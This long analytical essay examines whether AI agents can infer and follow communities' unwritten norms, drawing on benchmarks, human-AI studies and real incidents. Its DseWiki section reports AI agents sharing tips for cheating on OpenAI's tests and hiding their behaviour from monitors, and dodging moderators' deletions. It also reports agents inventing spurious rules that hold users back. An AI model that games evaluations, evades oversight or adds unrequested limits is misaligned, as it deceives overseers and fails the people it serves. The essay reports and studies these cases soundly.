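The Direct Edit module receives sample conversations and edits the draft to match their patterns. It never states a rule, so nobody can check which norm it inferred. Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two and then edits the draft to comply. A person could read that description and correct it, but if it is wrong, every edit based on it will probably be wrong too. Both designs learn from examples of members who comply, so they have little basis for distinguishing a norm from a habit.

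The Contrastive module also uses the newcomer's rejected messages. Since the refusals come without an explanation, it first checks whether each reply engages with the question and counts any that doesn't as a sanction. It then searches for the simplest rule that the members' messages follow and the rejected ones break. After later discussions, it checks the rule against the transcripts and revises it if it was too broad or too narrow.

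The Theory of Mind module records what the newcomer believes about the norm and what it is still unsure of. It also estimates what each of the other agents thinks the norm is and how strongly that agent is teaching or enforcing it. It combines all of this into a new guess about the norm, giving more weight to agents that seem to be teaching. With two other agents, each update takes five language model calls, compared with one for Infer + Edit.

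Even agents designed to consider sanctions often copied members' personal quirks along with the norm. This mistake is easy to make after a refusal. Suppose that every member's messages contain a star and one member also writes entirely in lowercase. The newcomer's rejected message has neither feature, so comparing it with that member's messages won't show which one mattered. Comparing the members with each other is more useful, because those who use capital letters still get answers. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future agents be designed to check whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a particular feature.

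A newcomer could find out by dropping one feature at a time and watching the reaction. This is harmless when the feature is lowercase writing, but the equivalent test at the tool library is to take a second drill and see who complains, which inconveniences other members so that the agent can learn. Some of the modules' prompts also say to look for surface features such as symbols and formatting, a hint that newcomers to a real community don't get.

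### When to ask a member

Asking is better than inferring when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the effort of asking. Suppose the other members lose 10 points if the agent breaks a real one-tool limit, and the fence-builder loses 3 if it obeys an imaginary one. Messaging the desk settles the matter, at a loss of 0.2. If the agent believes the norm exists with probability p, booking four tools has an expected loss of 10p and booking one has an expected loss of 3(1 − p). Asking is best when both are above 0.2, which is when p is between 0.02 and about 0.93. The agent should ask when p is 0.16, 0.39 or 0.87, and book one tool without asking when p is 0.98.

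An agent can also learn things by asking that it couldn't learn by watching. The volunteer may explain that the limit applies only on weekends, that a drill and its bits count as one tool, or that the person who scolds everybody is wrong. He can say whether he thinks the limit is fair and whether he has heard another member complain about it.

He may also recognise a breach without being able to state the norm, as with how far to stand from someone. Leibo and colleagues add that people asked for a reason in such cases make one up afterwards. An agent will therefore probably learn more by asking "May she take the drill and the ladder on Saturday?" than by asking for the library's general policy. A general question might also create a rule, if a volunteer who had never thought about limits feels obliged to name one.

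The agent also has to choose whom to ask. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier kind of module that learns from its peers which of several possible institutions a group treats as authoritative. On a forum, a moderator may settle what will stay up, but long-standing members may know better what others will resent.

One answer is still only one person's report. In Ren and colleagues' simulated village, agents pick up norms from conversation and observation. Before adopting a norm, an agent checks whether it matches the conversation it came from, whether the agent already holds it, whether the agent has confused what people do with what they ought to do, and whether the norm conflicts with its other norms. The last check could make an agent reject a genuine local norm because it learned something different elsewhere. None of these checks establishes whether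 anyone else agrees with the speaker, which an agent could often find out by looking at the log or asking a second member.

Questions become a burden when many agents ask them. If a hundred members' agents each write to the desk, the volunteer spends an evening answering them, and the penalty for each question rises above 0.2 points. If the penalty is 2 points, asking is the best choice only when the agent's belief lies between 0.2 and about 0.33. It would be better for the agents to look for an earlier answer first and for the volunteer to post his reply on the booking page.

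## How well current models infer and follow unwritten norms

An agent can only ask about a norm if it suspects one exists. Current language models have learned a great deal about everyday manners, but often fail to apply it until someone reminds them. They have more trouble with local, arbitrary norms, which they can only learn from the people and agents around them.

### Predicting familiar norms

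In January 2023, 555 Americans rated the appropriateness of everyday behaviour, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked language models to estimate the average rating for each of 555 scenarios. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, as the participants' ratings had to be, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of them, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 per cent.

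The comparison favours the models, because they had to estimate the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema would count as inaccurate, even if they knew that most Americans dislike it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard. That is probably true of laughing at a job interview. But where members of a group privately reject a norm that they think others support, the average of their private opinions would mislead an agent about what the group enforces.

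The models also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, presumably because people were thinking of hymn books and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. All four models underrated mumbling at the cinema, which is the most considerate way to talk there. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a community visited by many agents can't count on their mistakes cancelling out, even if the agents use models from different companies.

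Models do much worse at predicting how norms vary between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all estimated the differences between societies at about half their real size or less. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour: for the average scenario, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about the first two.

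When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match. An agent that relies on general manners will therefore tend to follow a model's idea of American manners. A tool library is also much smaller than a country, and nobody has surveyed its members.

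### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can know that queue-jumping is rude and still jump a queue. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, a model sees a first-person view, receives an ordinary goal and plans actions to reach it. It can reach the goal politely or rudely, for example by using a crosswalk or by walking straight across the road. The instructions don't mention the norm.

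Taken together, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A broad reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. Without a reminder, the models never returned a shared object after using it, but when told the rule, they did so half the time.

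Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause, using Gemini 3 Pro. Giving it general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. Describing the relevant objects and their locations, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67.1 per cent. So the model mostly had the knowledge it needed but didn't connect it to the scene. Some of the gain may come from reading a description instead of interpreting an image, and difficulty interpreting images would matter less for an agent that works with text.

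As reminders made the guidance more explicit, the models overlooked the norm less often, but the share of trials in which they sacrificed either the goal or the norm to achieve the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. For example, a booking agent that learns members take one tool at a time might book nothing.

### Learning an arbitrary norm

A model can predict survey answers and follow familiar etiquette without learning anything new about a community. *NormGym* tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar norms, using 50 hidden norms that its designers made arbitrary so that a model could not already know them. The model plays a newcomer in a simulated café with several other agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts mark their social groups. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

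The newcomer is told in its prompt to infer the group's norm, and it has 200 steps to do so. After every step it writes down its best guess and how confident it is. At least one other agent doesn't know the norm and keeps breaking it, so the newcomer can learn from the sanctions that agent receives as well as from its own. The newcomer then has to act on its final guess, without revising it, in three new episodes in the café and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library. In these episodes, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm by design. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

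The norms fall into four families. The table gives an example of each and the percentage of café episodes in which the three strongest models succeeded.

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
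| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 |
| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 |

Four smaller open models succeeded in between 0 and 3.3 per cent of episodes. The strongest models had little trouble with the task itself. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 95.7 per cent for reaching its goals, whether or not it broke the norm. Its success rate in new places was 51.3 per cent, almost as high as in the café, so it had learned more than a set of safe routes through one room.

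When GPT-5.6 Sol received the norm in writing, its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. This removed about five-sixths of its failures, so the model mainly lacked the ability to find out what the norm was.

The human average of 88 per cent counts only the best performance on each norm, so it doesn't show that people are twice as good as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If all the norms were equally hard, people who succeeded 41 per cent of the time would produce the same average, because 1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88. The human test does show that people can learn most of these norms from the evidence available.

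### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps, then levelled off before they were fully accurate, although sanctions continued. They improved most after a model's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after a model watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It held to this supposed rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty, and revised it only when it received a penalty itself.

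The design of the test may explain part of this. When the newcomer broke the norm, its prompt included a note about the sanction, and its memory listed several earlier ones. When another agent broke the norm, the newcomer had to spot a red cross in an image, and the sanction wasn't recorded separately in memory. A fairer comparison would record both kinds of sanction in the same way. But the test's design can't fully explain the 173 moves, because the prompt listed the other agents' positions at every step.

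If the weakness is real, communities will bear the loss. A person joining the tool library can see someone get a cold look for taking three drills and decide to take one. An agent that learns only from its own sanctions has to take too many drills itself before it learns not to. If it keeps no memory between errands, or if each member has a separate agent, members will have to correct the same mistake many times.

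*NormGym* also tested whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would help. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best results came from training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It became much better at those exercises, but its success rate in the full test rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes). It still learned almost nothing from what happened to other agents. The experiment used one small model, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from training a stronger one.

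Simply punishing breaches can backfire. The researchers also trained simple networks from scratch by trial and error. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, one of these networks scored perfectly on reaching its goals in the café, though it usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties, that score fell to 10.7 per cent, and the network spent more than half its steps waiting. Its success rate rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. A developer who penalised an agent for every complaint might likewise get one that avoids giving offence by doing very little.

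### Copying too much

Wynn and colleagues studied the opposite mistake, following norms that don't exist. In their debates, a newcomer that broke the hidden norm couldn't see the other agents' answers. The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B and worked through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each.

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. But the researchers didn't mention in its prompt that a norm might exist. They only encouraged it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage. It might reasonably have tried to be friendlier or explain its reasoning better, without wondering whether its messages needed a star symbol. Models in *NormAct* did better after just a hint that norms were relevant. Memory alone may therefore have failed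 more because the newcomer didn't suspect a norm than because it couldn't work one out.

Adding a normative module to edit the newcomer's drafts helped a lot. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B produced messages that followed the norm 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the smaller GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 8B. The easiest norms required adding a symbol or a set phrase. Norms that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, had a success rate of only 17 per cent. Some of those failures are probably counting errors, since a model can know the rule and still miscount.

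Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits unrelated to the norm. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The module inferred this rule, but it also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Perhaps the modules copied these habits because copying was harmless. To test this, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that could tell the norm from the habits would have dropped the sonnets. But with Gemma 4 31B, correct answers and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children do better in comparable experiments that Wynn and colleagues cite, copying fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

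This result is stronger evidence against the modules instructed to identify the norm than against the Direct Edit module, which was instructed to match past conversations. Copying every pattern is a fair reading of that instruction.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do better

A similar test in *NormGym* appears to contradict these results. It used eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm.

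One likely reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those that ran the modules in the debates. The task was also easier because the red cross appears at the moment of the breach, which narrows the possible causes to one move. In a debate, the newcomer has a whole message refused, and any feature of it could be at fault. The researchers chose norms that the model had already mastered, so the test shows only that the habit seldom spoiled something that had worked before.

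The two studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit. In the café study, an agent succeeded if it reached its goals in time without breaking the norm, so it could copy the pauses unnecessarily and still succeed.

The models' written guesses suggest that they did adopt unnecessary rules. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest success rate, often listed four or more rules, and 43 per cent of the rules it stated were spurious. In one case it correctly described how the queue should bend but added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody enforced. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because stronger models are better at finding the real norm but may also add imaginary ones.

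When an agent follows an imaginary norm, its user bears most of the loss, and the community is usually bothered less than it would be by a breach of a real norm. If the fence-builder's agent wrongly decides that members may not borrow ladders on Saturdays, nobody at the library will complain, and she may never learn why she didn't get one.

### Giving agents the principles

Researchers can also work out a norm and give it to the agent. Yang, Liu and colleagues did this for a simple traffic game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026). One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross the same spot first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Crossing first earns another 50, while a crash leaves the vehicle's player with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

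From 3,456 games between people, the researchers identified three principles that separated good games from bad ones. The first is that players should make the outcome predictable early. To measure this, they estimated the probabilities of the three possible outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or crash) at each moment and calculated their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

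If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is about 1.58. If one outcome has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, h is about 0.57. In the best games h fell quickly, and in games that ended in a crash it stayed high until late.

The second principle is that one player should claim priority while the other yields. The researchers scored each player's conduct as an angle from 0 degrees (selfish) to 90 degrees (altruistic). In good games the two angles added up to about 90. A sum well below 90 meant both players were racing, and a sum well above it meant both were waiting. The third principle is that the player with the advantage should go first, whether that player has a head start or has less to lose in a crash.

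Language models are too slow to play a game that lasts about six seconds. Yang and colleagues therefore put the principles into the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recorded its decisions in replayed human games, and trained a small, fast network to imitate those decisions. Twenty-four new participants then played against this network and three others without knowing that their opponents were AI. When the prompt had included the principles, the person and the network together scored nearly four times as much as they did with a plain prompt, and 43 per cent more than two people did.

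Much of that gain was possible without the three principles. They did only 12 per cent better than a prompt that simply put avoiding a crash ahead of crossing first, which implies that the simpler prompt beat pairs of people by about 28 per cent. Still, in games between networks, those trained to copy human players did worse than the one based on the principles, even when they had copied only the best games. Describing what good players did seems to have conveyed something that copying their games did not.

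The third principle would be bad to follow on a real street. It makes the vehicle more assertive because its player has less to lose in a crash, so the party more likely to be hurt has to give way. People in the game tended to play this way, and an agent could therefore learn the pattern accurately and still be wrong to follow it.

### How far the results apply to real communities

Real communities are in some ways harder than these tests. *NormGym* has one fixed norm at a time, and every breach draws an immediate public sanction. At the tool library, several norms apply at once, members disagree about some of them, and the only sanction may be a remark that the agent never hears. The established agents in the café follow a script, so they can't relax a norm, forgive a newcomer or change their minds.

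In other ways, real communities are easier. Most unwritten norms make some sense, so an agent that understood why people share tools could guess the one-tool limit without seeing anyone punished. It couldn't work out a rule against moving on every third turn this way. The newcomer in the café also can't ask anyone questions, which would usually be the quickest way to learn. And a single breach there counts as a complete failure, while most clubs forgive a new member's first mistake.

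Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models than the ones these studies tested, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can now do. But GPT-5.4 was no better than the older GPT-5 at judging how norms differ between societies, and GPT-5's estimates of American ratings were slightly less accurate on average than GPT-4.5's. Ability at mathematics or programming is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn a community's expectations.

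### What this means for the three positions

An agent can follow local norms by default only if it can identify them. If agents miss about half of the arbitrary norms and invent others, instructing them to follow local norms isn't enough. They also need to look for norms before acting, since a hint that norms are relevant makes models more likely to follow them, and to ask when the evidence is thin. An agent's confidence may be a poor guide to when it should ask, given how long GPT-5.6 Sol kept a belief that the evidence contradicted.

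The results are more encouraging for people who want agents to follow only stated rules. Models follow norms far better when they are written down, so a community that expects many agents has a strong practical reason to write its norms down. But this doesn't show that agents may ignore unwritten norms. If an agent can't learn what a library's members expect, its developer has a reason to limit what it may book without checking. Writing a norm down doesn't guarantee compliance either, since the models in *NormAct* still broke more than a third of the norms that their instructions stated outright.

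The tests provide the least evidence on the view that agents should follow only norms that pass a moral test. Some of the norms in *NormGym* assign doors and seats by the colour of people's shirts, and models score by following them. In a real café, an agent that found separate doors for different social groups should stop and ask why. In the test, a model that refused on principle would get the same score as one that never noticed the norm. To apply a moral test, an agent also has to judge whether community members endorse a norm, which depends on reading their reactions to each other, and current models seem to be worst at that.

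An experiment in real communities could settle much of the practical question. Researchers could recruit several dozen lending libraries and forums, then interview members privately about what they expect of each other and which of those expectations they dislike. Each new member would then be randomly assigned one of three kinds of agent. The first would follow only stated rules and instructions, the second would infer and follow local norms, and the third would do the same but could also ask a member. In half the communities, volunteers would first write a one-page list of their norms. Members would rate the agents' conduct without knowing which kind they were dealing with, and researchers would count the errands agents completed, the breaches members resented, the norms agents inferred that didn't exist, and the questions agents asked.

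If the agents that inferred norms caused only slightly more resentment than those that could ask, and rarely held their users back for no reason, following local norms by default would be practical. If the one-page list removed most of the resentment regardless of the agent's instructions, communities would do better to write their norms down. The private interviews would also show whether agents had been upholding norms that most members wanted to drop. But none of these results would settle whether an agent that can follow such norms should do so.

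## What agents have done in wikis, forums and code projects

*NormGym* and similar tests put one newcomer among a few established members, but real communities face far more newcomers. In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers review before accepting or rejecting it. Because agents are many, fast and cheap to run, they may owe a community more than a human visitor does.

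### Norms that depend on effort

Many unwritten norms work only because contributing takes effort. People easily keep to sending a project one request at a time because few could write two good ones at once. Experienced programmers leave easy tasks to beginners partly because they have better uses for their time. The expectation that they will do so was central to a 2026 dispute over an agent's patch to matplotlib. Volunteers can promise to read every submission as long as writing one takes much longer than reading it.

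Suppose a contributor spends five hours on a patch and a maintainer spends 30 minutes reviewing it (the figures are invented). One maintainer can then keep up with ten contributors. If an agent cuts the contributor's time to three minutes, one contributor can keep ten maintainers busy, even if that contributor is as considerate as before. Treude and Baltes quote the policy of Ghostty, a terminal program, according to which agents have removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit low-effort contributions.

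Agents can follow a norm and still defeat its purpose by acting much faster than people. The tool library's one-tool limit shares tools fairly only when everyone books at about the same slow pace. Suppose weekend bookings open at midnight, and one second later a hundred members' agents each reserve a tool. No agent exceeds the limit, but members who book by hand in the morning find nothing left.

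A considerate person who could send a hundred patches in a day would also have to hold back. The same standard applies to people and agents, but agents need more restraint because they can do more. This matters most for developers, because their choices about how an agent treats booking pages apply in every library its users belong to. A developer should consider what would happen if every copy of the agent did the same thing.

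### Agents on DseWiki and Wikipedia

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that had gone largely quiet by 2026. In May and June, AI agents used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they exchanged tips for cheating on tests OpenAI was running on them and for hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The company confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, and described it as misalignment, which is when an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

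Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, or about 250 a day. The independent researchers who found the edits counted about 17,000 on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

The explicit requirements that the agents broke were mainly OpenAI's, since they were trying to get around its tests and restrictions. Anyone can edit DseWiki, but the agents breached an unwritten expectation that people edit its pages for the sake of the wiki and its readers. One stray message on a quiet wiki would have been a small nuisance, but 15,000 took volunteers weeks to clean up.

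*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, which was a clear sanction. One agent noticed that the deletions were proceeding alphabetically and pointed the others to a backup page that the moderators would reach last. Better training in recognising norms would not have helped the wiki, because the agent had recognised the sanction but had no disposition to respect the norms behind it.

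The edits stopped abruptly after the site had visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI could quickly stop the edits, while the volunteers could only keep deleting them.

After reports of this kind, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites for similar activity. It announced on 5 October 2026 that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's finding that nobody had sought approval. The edits therefore broke a stated rule.

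Almost all of the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people practise editing out of general readers' sight. A person who made the same edits probably wouldn't have broken any rule, because the approval process is for bots. A few other edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation considers those potentially malicious, and they would have been wrong even if a person had made them.

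The agents also sent Wikimedia millions of requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches its database of facts. The foundation thinks this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. OpenAI has so far found no confirmation of a link, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026).

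The service exists to answer queries, so the objection is mostly to the total number of them. In slides for a meeting of internet researchers, the Wikimedia Foundation says that its content is free but its infrastructure is not, and that it expects reusers to support the infrastructure according to their use. This expectation falls between a stated rule and an unwritten norm. The foundation has written it down, but a visiting agent would be unlikely to look for it in slides, and robots.txt has no standard way to express it.

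The Wikimedia Foundation worries about how much effort it took to uncover the activity, and about smaller sites that lack the resources for such an investigation (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It wants AI systems, at a minimum, to let site owners identify them easily and choose how the systems interact with their sites. Without identification, a community can't tell whether a hundred new accounts all belong to the same visitor.

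### Undisclosed bots on Change My View

Change My View is a subreddit with 3.8 million members, where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there to test whether they could change people's minds. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments, some written in the voice of a sexual assault survivor or a domestic violence counsellor. Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The bots therefore had less independence than the agents on DseWiki.

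The Zurich researchers broke the forum's stated ban on undisclosed AI-written comments. They also went against an expectation that researchers ask first, telling the moderators only afterwards in what they called a "disclosure step". The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams and had no objection to an OpenAI study that used an offline archive of the forum, according to a 404 Media report reposted by Administrata.

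Members also expected that someone who describes surviving an assault is describing their own life. They may answer such a comment with private experiences. A rule against undisclosed AI protects them only partly, because a person could invent the same story without AI.

Even one of these comments would have deceived whoever answered it, so limiting the bots to a human pace would not have made the experiment acceptable. They posted only about 14 comments a day, which is hardly noticeable on a forum of this size. Automation did matter in another respect, because running each account took so little effort that one team could keep up dozens at once.

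Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

### The load on open-source maintainers

Open-source projects provide the best measurements of the work AI contributions create for volunteers. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", a word for low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 of the projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026.

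Maintainers accepted only 11 of these pull requests, which is unsurprising because people rarely accept something after calling it slop. Their reasons for flagging or closing the pull requests are more informative. The table first lists reasons based on a written policy, then reasons that appeal to expectations about how people contribute.

| Reason the maintainer gave | Basis | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
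| Broke the project's AI policy | Written | 141 |
| Broke its other contribution guidelines | Written | 88 |
| Made a pointless change | Expectation | 92 |
| Fixed a problem that never occurs, or added a feature nobody had discussed | Expectation | 46 |
| Was unreasonably large or small | Expectation | 37 |
| Came from an author who never replied | Expectation | 20 |
| Took over an issue assigned to someone else or still under discussion | Expectation | 15 |
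| Addressed only trivial matters | Expectation | 5 |

The written reasons total 229 and the expectations 215. The two groups overlap, because maintainers could give several reasons and some projects write these expectations down. Still, a contributor who followed only the written policies could easily have sent something maintainers considered a waste of their time. Maintainers gave no reason for another 439 pull requests, so the contributors would have had little to learn from.

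The pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. The typical account opened one, and a few prolific senders didn't create most of the load. If every account had stopped after its first request, maintainers would still have had 1,074 to deal with. Each sender may reasonably have thought that one more would make no difference.

The study probably undercounts the problem, because it could find only projects that use these particular words. Some of the flagged work may also have come from inexperienced people rather than AI. By this measure, fewer than one project in a hundred was affected, and two projects accounted for 42 per cent of the total. Afroz and colleagues, whose study Raskin and colleagues summarise, found a broader change across 294 projects in 2025. Pull requests increased, and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them, particularly from one-time contributors.

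Reviewing AI-generated code also takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by agents, of which projects merged 28.3 per cent instantly. But agents often abandoned the work when reviewers gave subjective feedback. When that happens, a maintainer who has explained what the project prefers, as she would to a beginner, has wasted her time.

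However, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7 per cent of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Together with the instant merges, this suggests that projects would lose a good deal of useful work if agents stopped contributing.

Projects could let AI systems review what AI systems write. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025. People's pull requests went through review more efficiently, but maintainers had more to review because submissions rose sharply. Human contributions later declined, while bot contributions stayed higher. Faster review seems to have removed another limit on submissions, much as AI had already done by making contributions easier to write.

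### How a group of agents settles on a convention

If agents become a large share of a community's members, they may also change its norms. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how groups of language models form their own conventions.

In each round of a "naming game", two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each pick a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. The agents remember their last five rounds, but they aren't told that they belong to a group or that the group should agree on anything.

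The groups nevertheless came to use a single letter, by round 15 for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents repeated their first choice 99.4 per cent of the time if it matched their partner's and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it didn't. As a letter became more common, it matched more often, so more agents kept it.

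Every letter was equally good, but groups settled on some much more often than others. In the two-letter game, one model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first round, which is no different from chance, and 56.3 per cent of the time by the third. The difference came from how it handled conflicting experiences. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Groups of these agents tended to settle on M, even though a developer who tested one agent's first choice would have found no preference.

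Once a group had settled on a letter, it normally kept it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added a "committed minority" of agents that always used the other letter. A small minority produced a mixture of letters, but once the minority was large enough, the whole group switched. The size required ranged from 2 per cent of the group (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. In one model, groups that had started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

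The letters are only conventions, not norms. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, the models are now old, and no people took part. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when similar agents influence one another, but we can't use it to estimate how many agents it would take to change a forum's customs.

### Whether agents would freeze norms or replace them

Whether AI agents should follow unwritten norms probably depends on how they respond to other members. Agents that follow local norms by default would tend to keep those norms from changing, because each would take the others' compliance as evidence of a norm. Human members forget customs, get bored with them and sometimes break them to see what happens, which gives others a chance to learn that nobody minds. If most members were agents, people who wanted to drop a norm would have to persuade others who constantly saw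 agents following it.

Agents that ignore a community's customs could replace them with their own habits. Suppose a forum's members write short, informal posts, but agents running on one popular model always add headings and a summary. Those agents would act like the committed minority in the naming game, although nobody intended to change the forum. New members, including other agents, might then take headings to be the local style. Agents bound only by stated rules could easily have this effect, because no rule requires them to write like everyone else.

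The two could also combine, which may be the worst outcome. Agents could first move a community towards whatever habit their model tends to produce, then keep it there by copying one another.

So far, the clearest change in code projects is that maintainers have restricted who may contribute. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about how projects and companies are responding to coding agents, and restriction was the response most often reported as adopted. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone whom a maintainer has not vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code only from its maintainers. The sample isn't representative, since 22 of the documents came from companies selling related products. But maintainers raised unsettled expectations about contributing in all nine of the documents they wrote, and didn't complain about the strain on servers in any of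 them.

These restrictions replace the old open-source norm that maintainers consider a good patch even from a stranger. An agent that sends unwanted patches can therefore harm people who had nothing to do with it, especially human newcomers. They can no longer show their ability by sending a small fix, and maintainers may be suspicious of a new account. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers flagged or closed 82 pull requests because of the author's profile and 117 because the work looked AI-generated.

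### Written limits or deference to custom

One could accept all this and still deny that agents should defer to custom. If the problem is volume, a community can set a limit. GitHub now lets maintainers cap how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once, with exceptions for trusted contributors. A cap gives fair notice, software can enforce it, and agents don't have to guess it. Custom is a poor guide to volume because people who could only contribute slowly never had to decide how much was too much. The library can't learn how to handle a hundred agents at midnight from years of lending one tool at a time. And if agents do tend to freeze customs, a cap will be easier to change than a custom.

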